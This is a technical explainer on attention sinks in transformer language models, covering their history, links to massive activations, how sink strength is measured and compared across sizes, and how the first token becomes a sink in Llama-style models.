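# Attention sinks in language models and whether they come from architecture or model size

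## What an attention sink is and what the question asks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention inside a transformer language model, whatever the token means. In most models it is the first token of the text. Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models, and attention is the operation that moves information from one token to another, so it is odd that so much of it goes to a position that usually holds nothing worth moving. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, falls on a marker that stands before the text. (Elsewhere they attach the same 80% to the share of the model's attention heads that form strong sinks, which is a different quantity.)

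*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives heavy attention but carries little information. A surname that answers the user's question is therefore not a sink, even if many heads attend to it.

Researchers disagree about whether attention sinks come from the architecture (the fixed design of the network), from growth in model size, or from how developers train the models. The answer determines whether we can learn anything about sinks in a very large model by studying them in a small laboratory one.

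### Inside one transformer layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms every token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that every token has a running total, the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for Llama-style models as

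$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors of all tokens before block $i$, $F_i$ is the block's computation and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a vector. RMSNorm rescales each vector to a fixed length, so the block always works on inputs of ordinary size. Its output goes into the stream without any such rescaling. This is the pre-norm design, and it has a side effect: an extreme value that one block writes stays in the stream until another block cancels it. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the sum after each addition.

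The attention block runs several heads side by side. Each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head's output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

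The formula on the left is the softmax. The head dimension, $d_{\text{head}}$, is the length of the query and key vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, which a model must not use when it learns to predict the next one. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to the first. A final matrix combines the outputs of all heads, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

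Many models also insert special tokens, which mark structure and carry no text. The most common is the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). BERT, a 2018 Google model, puts [CLS] at the start of each input and [SEP] at the end of each passage. It has no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens both before and after it.

The problem starts with the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so for every token in every head the weights are positive and add up to one. A head therefore cannot give every token zero attention. Suppose a head compares a token with 100 candidates and none is relevant. If the scores are equal, each candidate gets a weight of 1/100, and the head outputs the average of 100 value vectors, which is noise. If the first token's score is instead 8 higher than the others, the softmax gives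 it about 97% of the weight ($e^8$ is about 2,981, against 99 for the other tokens together). If its value vector is also close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too. Researchers call this near-zero contribution a no-op.

Barbero and colleagues show a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. The value vector at BOS is the shortest in the sequence and the one at the apostrophe is the longest, as expected if the head switches between doing nothing and acting.

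### From null attention to attention sinks

Vig and Belinkov (2019) were the first to measure the pattern, in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They studied whether attention in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, follows grammar. Across 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 57% of attention on average went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. They concluded that tokens attend to the first position when nothing elsewhere is relevant, called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis. Vig (2019) also uses the term in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* and credits it to the joint paper. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar share, 52%, for GPT2-Medium, the next size up, on different text.

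BERT shows a related pattern with a different token, [SEP]. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the model's 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly, [SEP] would get about 1/64, since it occurs twice in 128 positions.

One explanation was that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. Clark and colleagues doubted this because [SEP] should then attend broadly over the passage, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. They preferred the no-op reading, partly because in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They also computed how much the model's training loss would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer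 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes to it have very little effect on the loss. This test is local, so it doesn't show what would happen if attention to [SEP] were removed altogether. The BERT result is still relevant to where sinks come from, because it shows that a sink requires neither a causal mask nor the first position.

The name "attention sink" came later, from an engineering problem. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as it writes, so the store grows with the text. Window attention limits the store by keeping only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept the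 latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, which confirmed that their content hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks. Their explanation has two parts. The softmax forces surplus attention to land somewhere, and the earliest tokens are the easiest to train for the job because nearly all later tokens can see them. They repeated the test on other models, using 400,000 tokens of books:

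| Model | Tokens in store | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Three of these models have about 7 billion parameters, yet losing the first tokens does mild damage to one of them and ruins another, so parameter count cannot explain the difference. The column measures how badly each model fails without its first tokens. It isn't a reliable ranking of sinks, because the models also differ in training data, position encoding and the length of the store.

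### Massive activations

Attention sinks occur alongside massive activations in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors take values far outside the normal range. They loosely define a massive activation as a value with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of the same layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. On a short input, at most four of about 40,000 values meet this definition. They always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

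The peak is 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. Within the LLaMA2 family, it halves from 7 to 13 billion parameters and rises more than tenfold at 70 billion, so it does not grow steadily with size. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Google's later Gemma-3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can hold, and turned into infinities.

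Sun, Chen and colleagues then tested whether these massive values matter by setting them to zero at the one layer where they first appear. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Perplexity also stayed at 5.47 when they replaced the massive values with their averages over 100 other texts. The model needs the values, but they carry no information about the particular input, so they work like constants stored in a token.

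Massive activations are also tied to attention. In LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the two tokens that hold them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks and massive activations should still not be treated as one thing, because a different arrangement of normalisation in their experiments suppressed the massive activations and left the sinks in place. Something that causes one may therefore not cause the other.

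### Architecture, size or training

The softmax argument suggests that sinks come from architecture. If attention weights must sum to one and heads often need to contribute nothing, a sink lets them do so. Changing the responsible part of the architecture should then remove sinks in models of every size. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced the softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar result for gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor, so a head can switch itself off directly. In a model with the design of Pythia-410M, the gate kept attention to the first token much lower throughout training. Both results fit the prediction,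 but the models are small by current standards.

"Architecture" may also cover several causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks are common across designs but don't all arise from the same mechanism, and that a remedy for one design may fail in another.

The argument for size starts from a different problem. Every attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and with enough layers or a long enough text the vectors become so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Attention that goes to a sink does no mixing. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far a small change in one token's input can move another token's final vector. The bound depends on depth, the number of heads and the length of the text, so they expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

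The strongest form of the size hypothesis predicts that small models have no sinks and that sinks grow with scale when everything else stays fixed. Gu and colleagues found sinks in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, and this counts against the first prediction. The second is harder to test because "size" covers parameters, depth, head dimension and the amount of training data, and developers usually increase several of these together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues single out head dimension and the lengths of the training texts, though text length is not an aspect of size.

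If training is responsible for sinks, they should differ between fully trained models that share a design and a size but had, for example, different learning rates or data. Gu and colleagues saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in a model of about 60 million parameters, but that isn't enough to show that training is responsible, because everything a network learns is missing at the start.

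Comparisons of published models rarely show which explanation is right, because the models differ in several ways at once. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows sinks through the training of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appear about 2% of the way through training. The timing differs between models, but so do the training text and the architecture, and the paper does not separate their effects. The three explanations can also all be true. The design might make a sink useful, training might produce it, and depth or head dimension might set its strength. Separating these effects requires training runs that change one thing at a time. If a design change removed sinks at 100 million parameters but not at 10 billion, that would be evidence against architecture as the only explanation. If sinks stayed equally strong from small to large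 models with the same design and data, that would be evidence against size.

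## How attention sinks are measured

To test whether a change in a model's design or size strengthens its attention sink, researchers often use the sink rate, which Gu and colleagues introduced. It is the share of the model's attention heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

### The sink rate

The calculation starts with a single head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and a text of $T$ tokens. As before, $\alpha_{ik}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$. The head's average attention to token $k$ is

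$$\bar{\alpha}_k^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The sum starts at $k$ because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to it. For the first token, the average therefore covers the whole text. A head counts as a sink head if its average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and the sink rate is the share of such heads among all $L$ layers with $H$ heads each:

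$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar{\alpha}_k^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, 108 sink heads give a rate of 75%. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and average the rate over 100 sequences of 64 tokens, without a BOS token.

They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. When they computed the rate at several thresholds and text lengths, it tended to fall as texts grew longer, most clearly at high thresholds. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict without being too sensitive to length, and they advise keeping text length fixed in any comparison.

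### Why the rate falls with text length

The softmax explains much of this fall. Suppose that a head gives every token the same score except the first, whose score is higher by a fixed lead $x$. A token with $T$ candidates then gives the first one a weight of

$$\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x} + T - 1}$$

In a 64-token sequence, the first token receives 30% of the attention if its pre-softmax score is about 3.3 higher than that of every other token, and 80% if it is about 5.5 higher. In a 4,096-token sequence, the same lead of 5.5 gives it only about 6%, because the attention is split with 4,095 other tokens instead of 63.

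These figures are for the last token of the text, which has the most candidates. The sink rate uses the average over all tokens, which is higher:

| Lead of the first token | Last token, 64-token text | Average, 64-token text | Last token, 4,096-token text | Average, 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 2.2 | 12.5% | 30% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 52% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
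| 5.5 | 80% | 89% | 6% | 17% |

A head with a lead of 5.5 is clearly a sink head at 64 tokens but falls below the threshold at 4,096, even though its preference for the first token is the same. In a trained model, the lead may be larger in longer texts, so the drop can be smaller.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, apply the 0.3 threshold to one layer at a time and count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads exceed it. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, 45 of 50 prompts met this condition at 64 tokens, but only 27 did at 256. They also varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, the required share of heads, and the number of early tokens they left out. The median layer at which sinks formed stayed the same in two models but varied between layers 6 and 11 in GLM-Z1.

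The table's first row shows that a head with no preference still gives the first token 7.4% of its attention on average in a 64-token text. This is far more than 1/64 because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to only two tokens, and so on. Yang and Song reduce this effect by leaving out the first 16 tokens. They also divide the average attention by what an even split would give over the same tokens. For a 64-token text, that even split is 2.8%, so a head at the 0.3 threshold gives the first token about 11 times as much.

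This baseline is easy to get wrong. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) leaves out only the first token. It compares an average of about 0.5 over 160 tokens with an even split of 1/160 and arrives at a factor of roughly 80. But only the last token can attend to 160 tokens. Averaging the even split over tokens 2 to 160 gives 2.9% and lowers the factor to about 17, which is still a strong sink.

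### Average attention and log-odds

A threshold also exaggerates small differences. If every head in one model gives the first token 29% of its attention and every head in another gives it 31%, the sink rates are 0% and 100%. A threshold can hide large differences too, because the rate stays the same when heads move from 35% to 95%.

The simplest alternative is average attention mass, the mean of $\bar{\alpha}_1$ over all heads. In the example, it is 29% for one model and 31% for the other. Average mass and the sink rate constrain each other only loosely. With a sink rate of 80%, average mass could be as low as about 24%, if the sink heads are just above the threshold and the others are near zero, or as high as 86%, if the sink heads put all their attention on the first token and the others are just below the threshold.

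Average mass has its own weakness, which is that a few very strong heads can hide many weak ones. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, use a median of log-odds instead. They wanted to predict how much a language model's text ability suffers when developers train it to process images. Their measure, Sink Strength, is

$$S = \mathrm{median}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

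where $a$ is the weight on the token that gets the most attention in a head. They take the median over heads, query positions and roughly the last ten layers, using 15 short prompts. A weight of 30% gives −0.85, 50% gives 0 and 88% gives 2. In softmax attention, these log-odds equal the top token's lead over all the other tokens combined.

Log-odds have no upper limit, so they still separate a weight of 95% (2.9) from one of 99% (4.6), but they also depend on sequence length. If a token's attention logit is 5.5 higher than that of each of 63 other tokens, its log-odds are 1.4, but with 4,095 others they fall to −2.8. Sink Strength also doesn't depend on whether the top token is the first one or is uninformative, so a head that always attends to the previous word could score highly without any sink.

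Average mass and log-odds can rank models in opposite orders. Choi and colleagues report that the language part of Molmo2-O, a vision-language model, gives the first token 25% of its attention on average, against 3% for Qwen2.5-VL. But the median log-odds are 0.24 for the text model Molmo2-O was built from and 1.18 for the one Qwen2.5-VL was built from. The comparison is imperfect because the averages are for the vision-language models while the log-odds are for the text models, and because the top token may not be the first token. Even so, saying that one model has "stronger sinks" than another means little without specifying the measure.

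### Attention that does not sum to one

The measures described so far assume that each token's attention weights sum to one. In sigmoid attention without normalisation they don't, so a weight of 0.3 is not necessarily 30% of the token's attention. Gu and colleagues therefore compute proxy scores by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights for that token, and then apply the usual threshold. For designs that allow negative weights, they take absolute values first.

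A proxy score shows how attention is distributed among tokens, but not how much attention there is in total. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.04 and each of 63 others 0.001. The first token's proxy score is 39%, which is above the threshold, although the head takes in almost nothing from any token. Proxy scores can therefore count an inactive head as a sink head. Because this error can only raise the measured rate of sink heads, the low rate for sigmoid attention, 2.46% with 1 billion parameters, is more convincing.

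The usual measure covers only the first token, so it can also miss a sink that has moved elsewhere. Gu and colleagues trained small models in which every head had an extra learned key, with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink rate was 0% at the first token and 73% at the extra key.

The same problem arises with GPT-OSS, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. Each of its heads has a built-in sink, a learned number $s$ that competes with the tokens in the softmax. If $z_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the weight is

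$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}}}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention that goes to $s$ without rescaling the rest, so a head can give almost no attention to any token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this design to "off-by-one" attention, an earlier proposal that adds a fixed constant to the denominator where GPT-OSS adds the learned term $e^s$. If 64 tokens all score 0 and $s$ is 5.5, about 79% of the attention goes to the built-in sink and each token gets about 0.3%. The head does almost nothing, as it would with an ordinary sink, but the sink rate at the first token does not count it.

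*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) measures attention to both the first token and the built-in sink. In a model with 124 million parameters, a built-in sink reduced the first token's share from 6.0% to 0.5% and took up that attention itself. In gpt-oss-20b, the built-in sink received between 34% and 48% of all attention. The two shares cannot simply be added, because the built-in sink's share is a fraction of all attention, while the first token's is a fraction of the attention that reaches real tokens. If the built-in sink takes 40% of all attention and the first token takes 6%, the first token's share under this method is 10%.

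A built-in sink may not fully replace the one at the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a GPT-OSS-style sink to its model, and the new sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

Apart from $s$, GPT-OSS is hard to measure because its layers alternate between full attention and a sliding window that lets each token see only the most recent ones. In a long text, the first token soon drops out of the window, so its weight in those layers is zero. Averaging over all layers would make the sink look weaker than it is, so Yang and Song measure GPT-OSS only at full-attention layers. A fair measurement also needs separate figures for the first token and the built-in sink.

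### Measuring the size of the first token's vector

Attention weights do not show how large the sink token's vector has become in the residual stream. Gu and colleagues measure this with a norm ratio, where the norm $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of a vector. They divide the norm of the first token's vector by the average norm of the others:

$$r = \frac{\lVert h_1 \rVert}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

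The ratio is more informative than the first token's norm alone. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma 7B, unusually, all token vectors start out very long, and the model shrinks the other tokens' vectors instead of enlarging the one at BOS. The first token's absolute norm would therefore not reveal that it had come to dominate.

A massive activation is defined by length concentrated in a few coordinates, which the norm ratio does not show. To measure this concentration, researchers compare the largest absolute coordinate with a typical one, such as the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 13,000 times the median. Yang and Song also use the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared coordinate, but a single extreme value inflates the RMS itself. The ratio of maximum to RMS can never exceed the square root of the number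 of coordinates measured, while the ratio of maximum to median has no such limit. For 64 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, the RMS limit is 512. It rises with the width of the model, so a wider model can reach a higher ratio for that reason alone.

A further measure is the first token's share of the total squared norm:

$$p = \frac{\lVert h_1 \rVert^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t \rVert^2}$$

If all the other vectors have the same length, the first token's share of the total squared length is $p = r^2/(r^2+T-1)$, where $r$ is the ratio of its length to theirs and $T$ is the number of tokens. A first token ten times as long as the others has 61% of the total in a text of 64 tokens and 2.4% in one of 4,096. At a ratio of 100, the shares are 99% and 71%. This share helps explain similarity scores such as CKA, which also depend on squared lengths.

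None of these quantities can replace a direct measurement of attention. When Yang and Song ran 50 prompts through Qwen3-8B, the largest coordinate first reached 10,000 times the median at layer 6 for every prompt, but the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. At least by these thresholds, a sink can form before the extreme value does.

### What to hold fixed when comparing sizes

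Two models of different sizes can get different scores for reasons unrelated to the strength of their sinks. A comparison should control for at least the following:

- Sequence length has to be the same, because a fixed preference for the first token yields less attention in a longer text. If the models handle different maximum lengths, both should still read texts of one length.
- BOS should be present for all models or absent for all, and ideally researchers report both. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma 7B, attention spread much more evenly. A model that has always seen BOS in training may therefore seem to have weak sinks when tested without it.
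- The prompts should be identical. Gu and colleagues found little difference between kinds of ordinary text, but random tokens lowered the sink rate of Mistral-7B from 97% to 75%. A single token repeated 64 times lowered it to zero. In Mistral's design, identical tokens produce identical vectors at every position, so the first one no longer stands out. GPT2-XL adds a separate vector for each position and still scored 62%.
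- The layers should correspond. If no head in the first two layers has a sink and every later head does, a model with 12 layers scores 83% and one with 80 layers scores 97.5%. The increase comes entirely from depth. Reporting each layer separately avoids this, as does leaving out the early layers in both models.
- The score needs room to rise. LLaMA3-8B already has a sink rate of 99%, so a larger model can exceed it by one point at most, however much more attention its heads give to the first token. Near this ceiling, average attention or log-odds are more informative.

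## How the first token becomes a sink inside a trained model

In a Llama-style model, the sink at the first token results from a chain of computations that starts in the earliest layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced it in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first token attends only to itself, and one or two early feed-forward blocks produce an enormous output from the resulting vector. Normalisation then turns this output into almost the same input for every later attention block, and many heads direct their surplus attention to the first token.

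### How the massive activation arises

The causal mask leaves the first token only itself to attend to, so the softmax gives it a weight of one in every head. If $\tilde h_1$ is the token's normalised vector, the attention block's output is

$$\sum_{i} W_O^{(i)\top} W_V^{(i)\top}\,\tilde h_1 = W_{VO}^{\top}\,\tilde h_1$$

where $W_V^{(i)}$ is the value matrix of head $i$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ is that head's part of the final matrix that combines the heads. The queries and keys have dropped out. The block simply multiplies the vector by one fixed matrix, in every text. For any later token, the output also depends on the tokens before it.

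Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed matrix moves the first token's vector towards a direction to which an early feed-forward block is extremely sensitive. They tested whether position matters more than the token itself by placing every token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there. The share was above 98% in all seven models tested, but the same tokens rarely produced massive activations at later positions. The exceptions at the first position were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their starting values.

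The amplification happens in the feed-forward block, which in these models has the form

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big)$$

The block computes two lists of numbers from the same vector, passes one of them through the function SiLU, multiplies the lists entry by entry ($\odot$) and mixes the products with a last matrix. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers near zero. For tokens with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changes very little. Each output coordinate $k$ is then a sum of products of two linear terms, which makes it quadratic in the input:

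$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \tilde h^{\top} S_k\,\tilde h \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $S_k$ is a matrix built from the block's weights. For the few coordinates that become massive, $S_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $s_\star$ is nearly the same for all of them. $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and $s_\star$, and $d$ appears because RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt d$.

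Hidden states in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 coordinates. Two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so the block's output for an ordinary token is about $\lambda_k$. For a token whose cosine with $s_\star$ is 0.5, the output is 1,024 times $\lambda_k$. The massive coordinates all depend on the same angle, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

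The output then enters the residual stream and stays there. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number the blocks in order, so that odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks:

| Model | Blocks in total | Adds the massive values | Cancels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

The massive values come from the feed-forward block of layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and of layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, too little to change them much. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the massive values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Without this cancellation, the normalisation before the model's output would erase nearly everything else in the first token's vector, and the model could hardly use that vector to predict the second token.

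### From a massive activation to a no-op

RMSNorm has a surprising effect on such a vector, which four coordinates are enough to show. Take two different tokens, A and B. The length of A is $\sqrt{1+1+4+0.25}=2.5$, and RMSNorm rescales it to $\sqrt4=2$, so it multiplies every coordinate by 0.8. The same holds for B. Now suppose that a feed-forward block adds 1,000 to the third coordinate of both:

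| | Vector | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 2, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.8, 1.6, 0.4) |
| B | (−2, 1, 0.5, 1) | (−1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8) |
| A plus 1,000 | (1, −1, 1,002, 0.5) | (0.002, −0.002, 2.000, 0.001) |
| B plus 1,000 | (−2, 1, 1,000.5, 1) | (−0.004, 0.002, 2.000, 0.002) |

The cosine between A and B is −0.24 before the addition and above 0.9999 after it. The normalised vectors are sparse, because only one coordinate is far from zero, and nearly constant across tokens, because almost nothing that distinguished the tokens is left. Their coordinates are also of ordinary size, since none can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 2 here and 64 in Llama 2 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same change in Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations differ before the amplifying block and have cosines close to 1 after it.

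The next attention block computes the first token's key from this sparse vector. A key normally mixes all the rows of the key matrix, but here only the few rows that correspond to massive coordinates contribute. The keys of such tokens therefore occupy one or two dimensions of the head's space and hardly change from one text to the next. In a sink head, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys. In other heads, the queries are about equally far from both, and no sink forms.

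What matters is the angle between query and key. Gu and colleagues split the match between them in LLaMA3-8B into three factors:

$$q\cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\,\cos(q,k)$$

The first token's key is shorter than the others, which by itself would reduce the attention it receives, but its cosine with the queries is high enough that it still gets a higher score. Suppose a head has dimension 128 and a query has length 20. An ordinary key of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.8 after the division by $\sqrt{128}$. A first key of length 8 with a cosine of 0.5 scores 7.1. In a text of 64 tokens where the other 63 keys are ordinary, the first token would receive about 76% of the last token's attention.

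The first token's value vector is also much shorter than those of other tokens. Gu and colleagues found this in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, GPT2-Large, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which is the no-op. Because the first token's normalised vector is almost the same in every text, training can make its value small without affecting the values of other tokens. The small contribution that remains is nearly constant, so later layers can compensate for it.

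The first token's keys and values may be short partly because of RMSNorm's learned scale, which multiplies each coordinate after normalization. The formulas so far have left this scale out because it can be merged into the next matrix. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's dominant coordinate has a value of 1.26 after scaling, against an average of 0.005 in the rest. Without the scale, the dominant value would be close to 64, so the scale at that coordinate must be about 0.02. The attention block therefore gets a very short input vector for the first token.

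### Full stops and line breaks

Massive activations also occur at full stops and line breaks, which, unlike the first token, can attend to earlier tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain this through the learned scale in RMSNorm. RMSNorm outputs a longer vector when the input's largest coordinates coincide with the largest scales, and the embeddings of these delimiters point almost exactly along the vector of scales. Their queries and keys are then unusually long, so in several heads of the early layers a delimiter attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. Its attention output is therefore nearly a fixed matrix times its own vector, as it is for the first token, and the feed-forward block amplifies the result.

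This does not explain why, in LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break in a text has massive activations. A second full stop should attend to itself just as strongly, and any attention it gave to the first would mix in a nearly identical vector.

### What sets the first token apart

The same value matrices act on every token, so the matrices alone don't explain why only the first token ends up near the sensitive direction. Three papers from 2026 examine this early stage and disagree about what the feed-forward block responds to.

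Li and colleagues start from the fact that the first token's attention output is its own value vector, while a later token's output is an average of many value vectors. They fed random tokens to Llama 2 7B and measured how much each coordinate of the attention output varied across inputs. The variation was greatest at the first position and fell sharply after it, because averaging cancels what is particular to individual tokens. They call this difference the variance discrepancy.

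They then followed it into the feed-forward block of the second layer (layer 1 in their numbering) and found a few "super neurons", entries of the intermediate list with exceptionally large incoming weights. Neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. Its outgoing weights are close to zero except at a few coordinates, such as 2533, which becomes massive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the same block, and probably the same amplifier. They report that the intermediate entries behind the massive coordinates have nearly parallel gate and up weights. Such a neuron roughly squares the input's projection onto a single direction.

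Li and colleagues also tested the cause directly, with two changes to a token in the middle of a text:

- They stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it and left all later tokens' attention as it was. It became a sink, in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.
- They moved the token's attention output $o$ further from the average value vector $\mu$, replacing it with $\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)$. As they raised $\lambda$, the token drew more and more attention. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ instead did not produce a sink.

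The masking test is the most direct evidence that the first token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself, since the test reproduces this condition at other positions. The other test narrows down what the model responds to. A network processing a single text can respond to how far one vector lies from the average, which the intervention changes, but not to variance, which is a property of many inputs.

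Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe a "P0-Sink Circuit" in the first two layers. They ran 1,024 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B without the BOS token. After two layers, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction in every sample. They argue that the first token's attention output, which is not mixed with information from other tokens, keeps a more consistent direction than the other tokens' outputs, and that the feed-forward blocks detect and amplify it.

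Their mathematical model treats each value vector as a shared part of length $\alpha$ plus a part specific to the token, with a total length of one. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, the expected squared length of its attention output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token attends only to itself, with a weight of one, so its output keeps its full length of one. With $\alpha=0.5$ and attention spread evenly over 64 tokens, the length falls to 0.51. Peng and colleagues measured a smaller decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at index 64. They conclude that the feed-forward blocks detect this difference in length.

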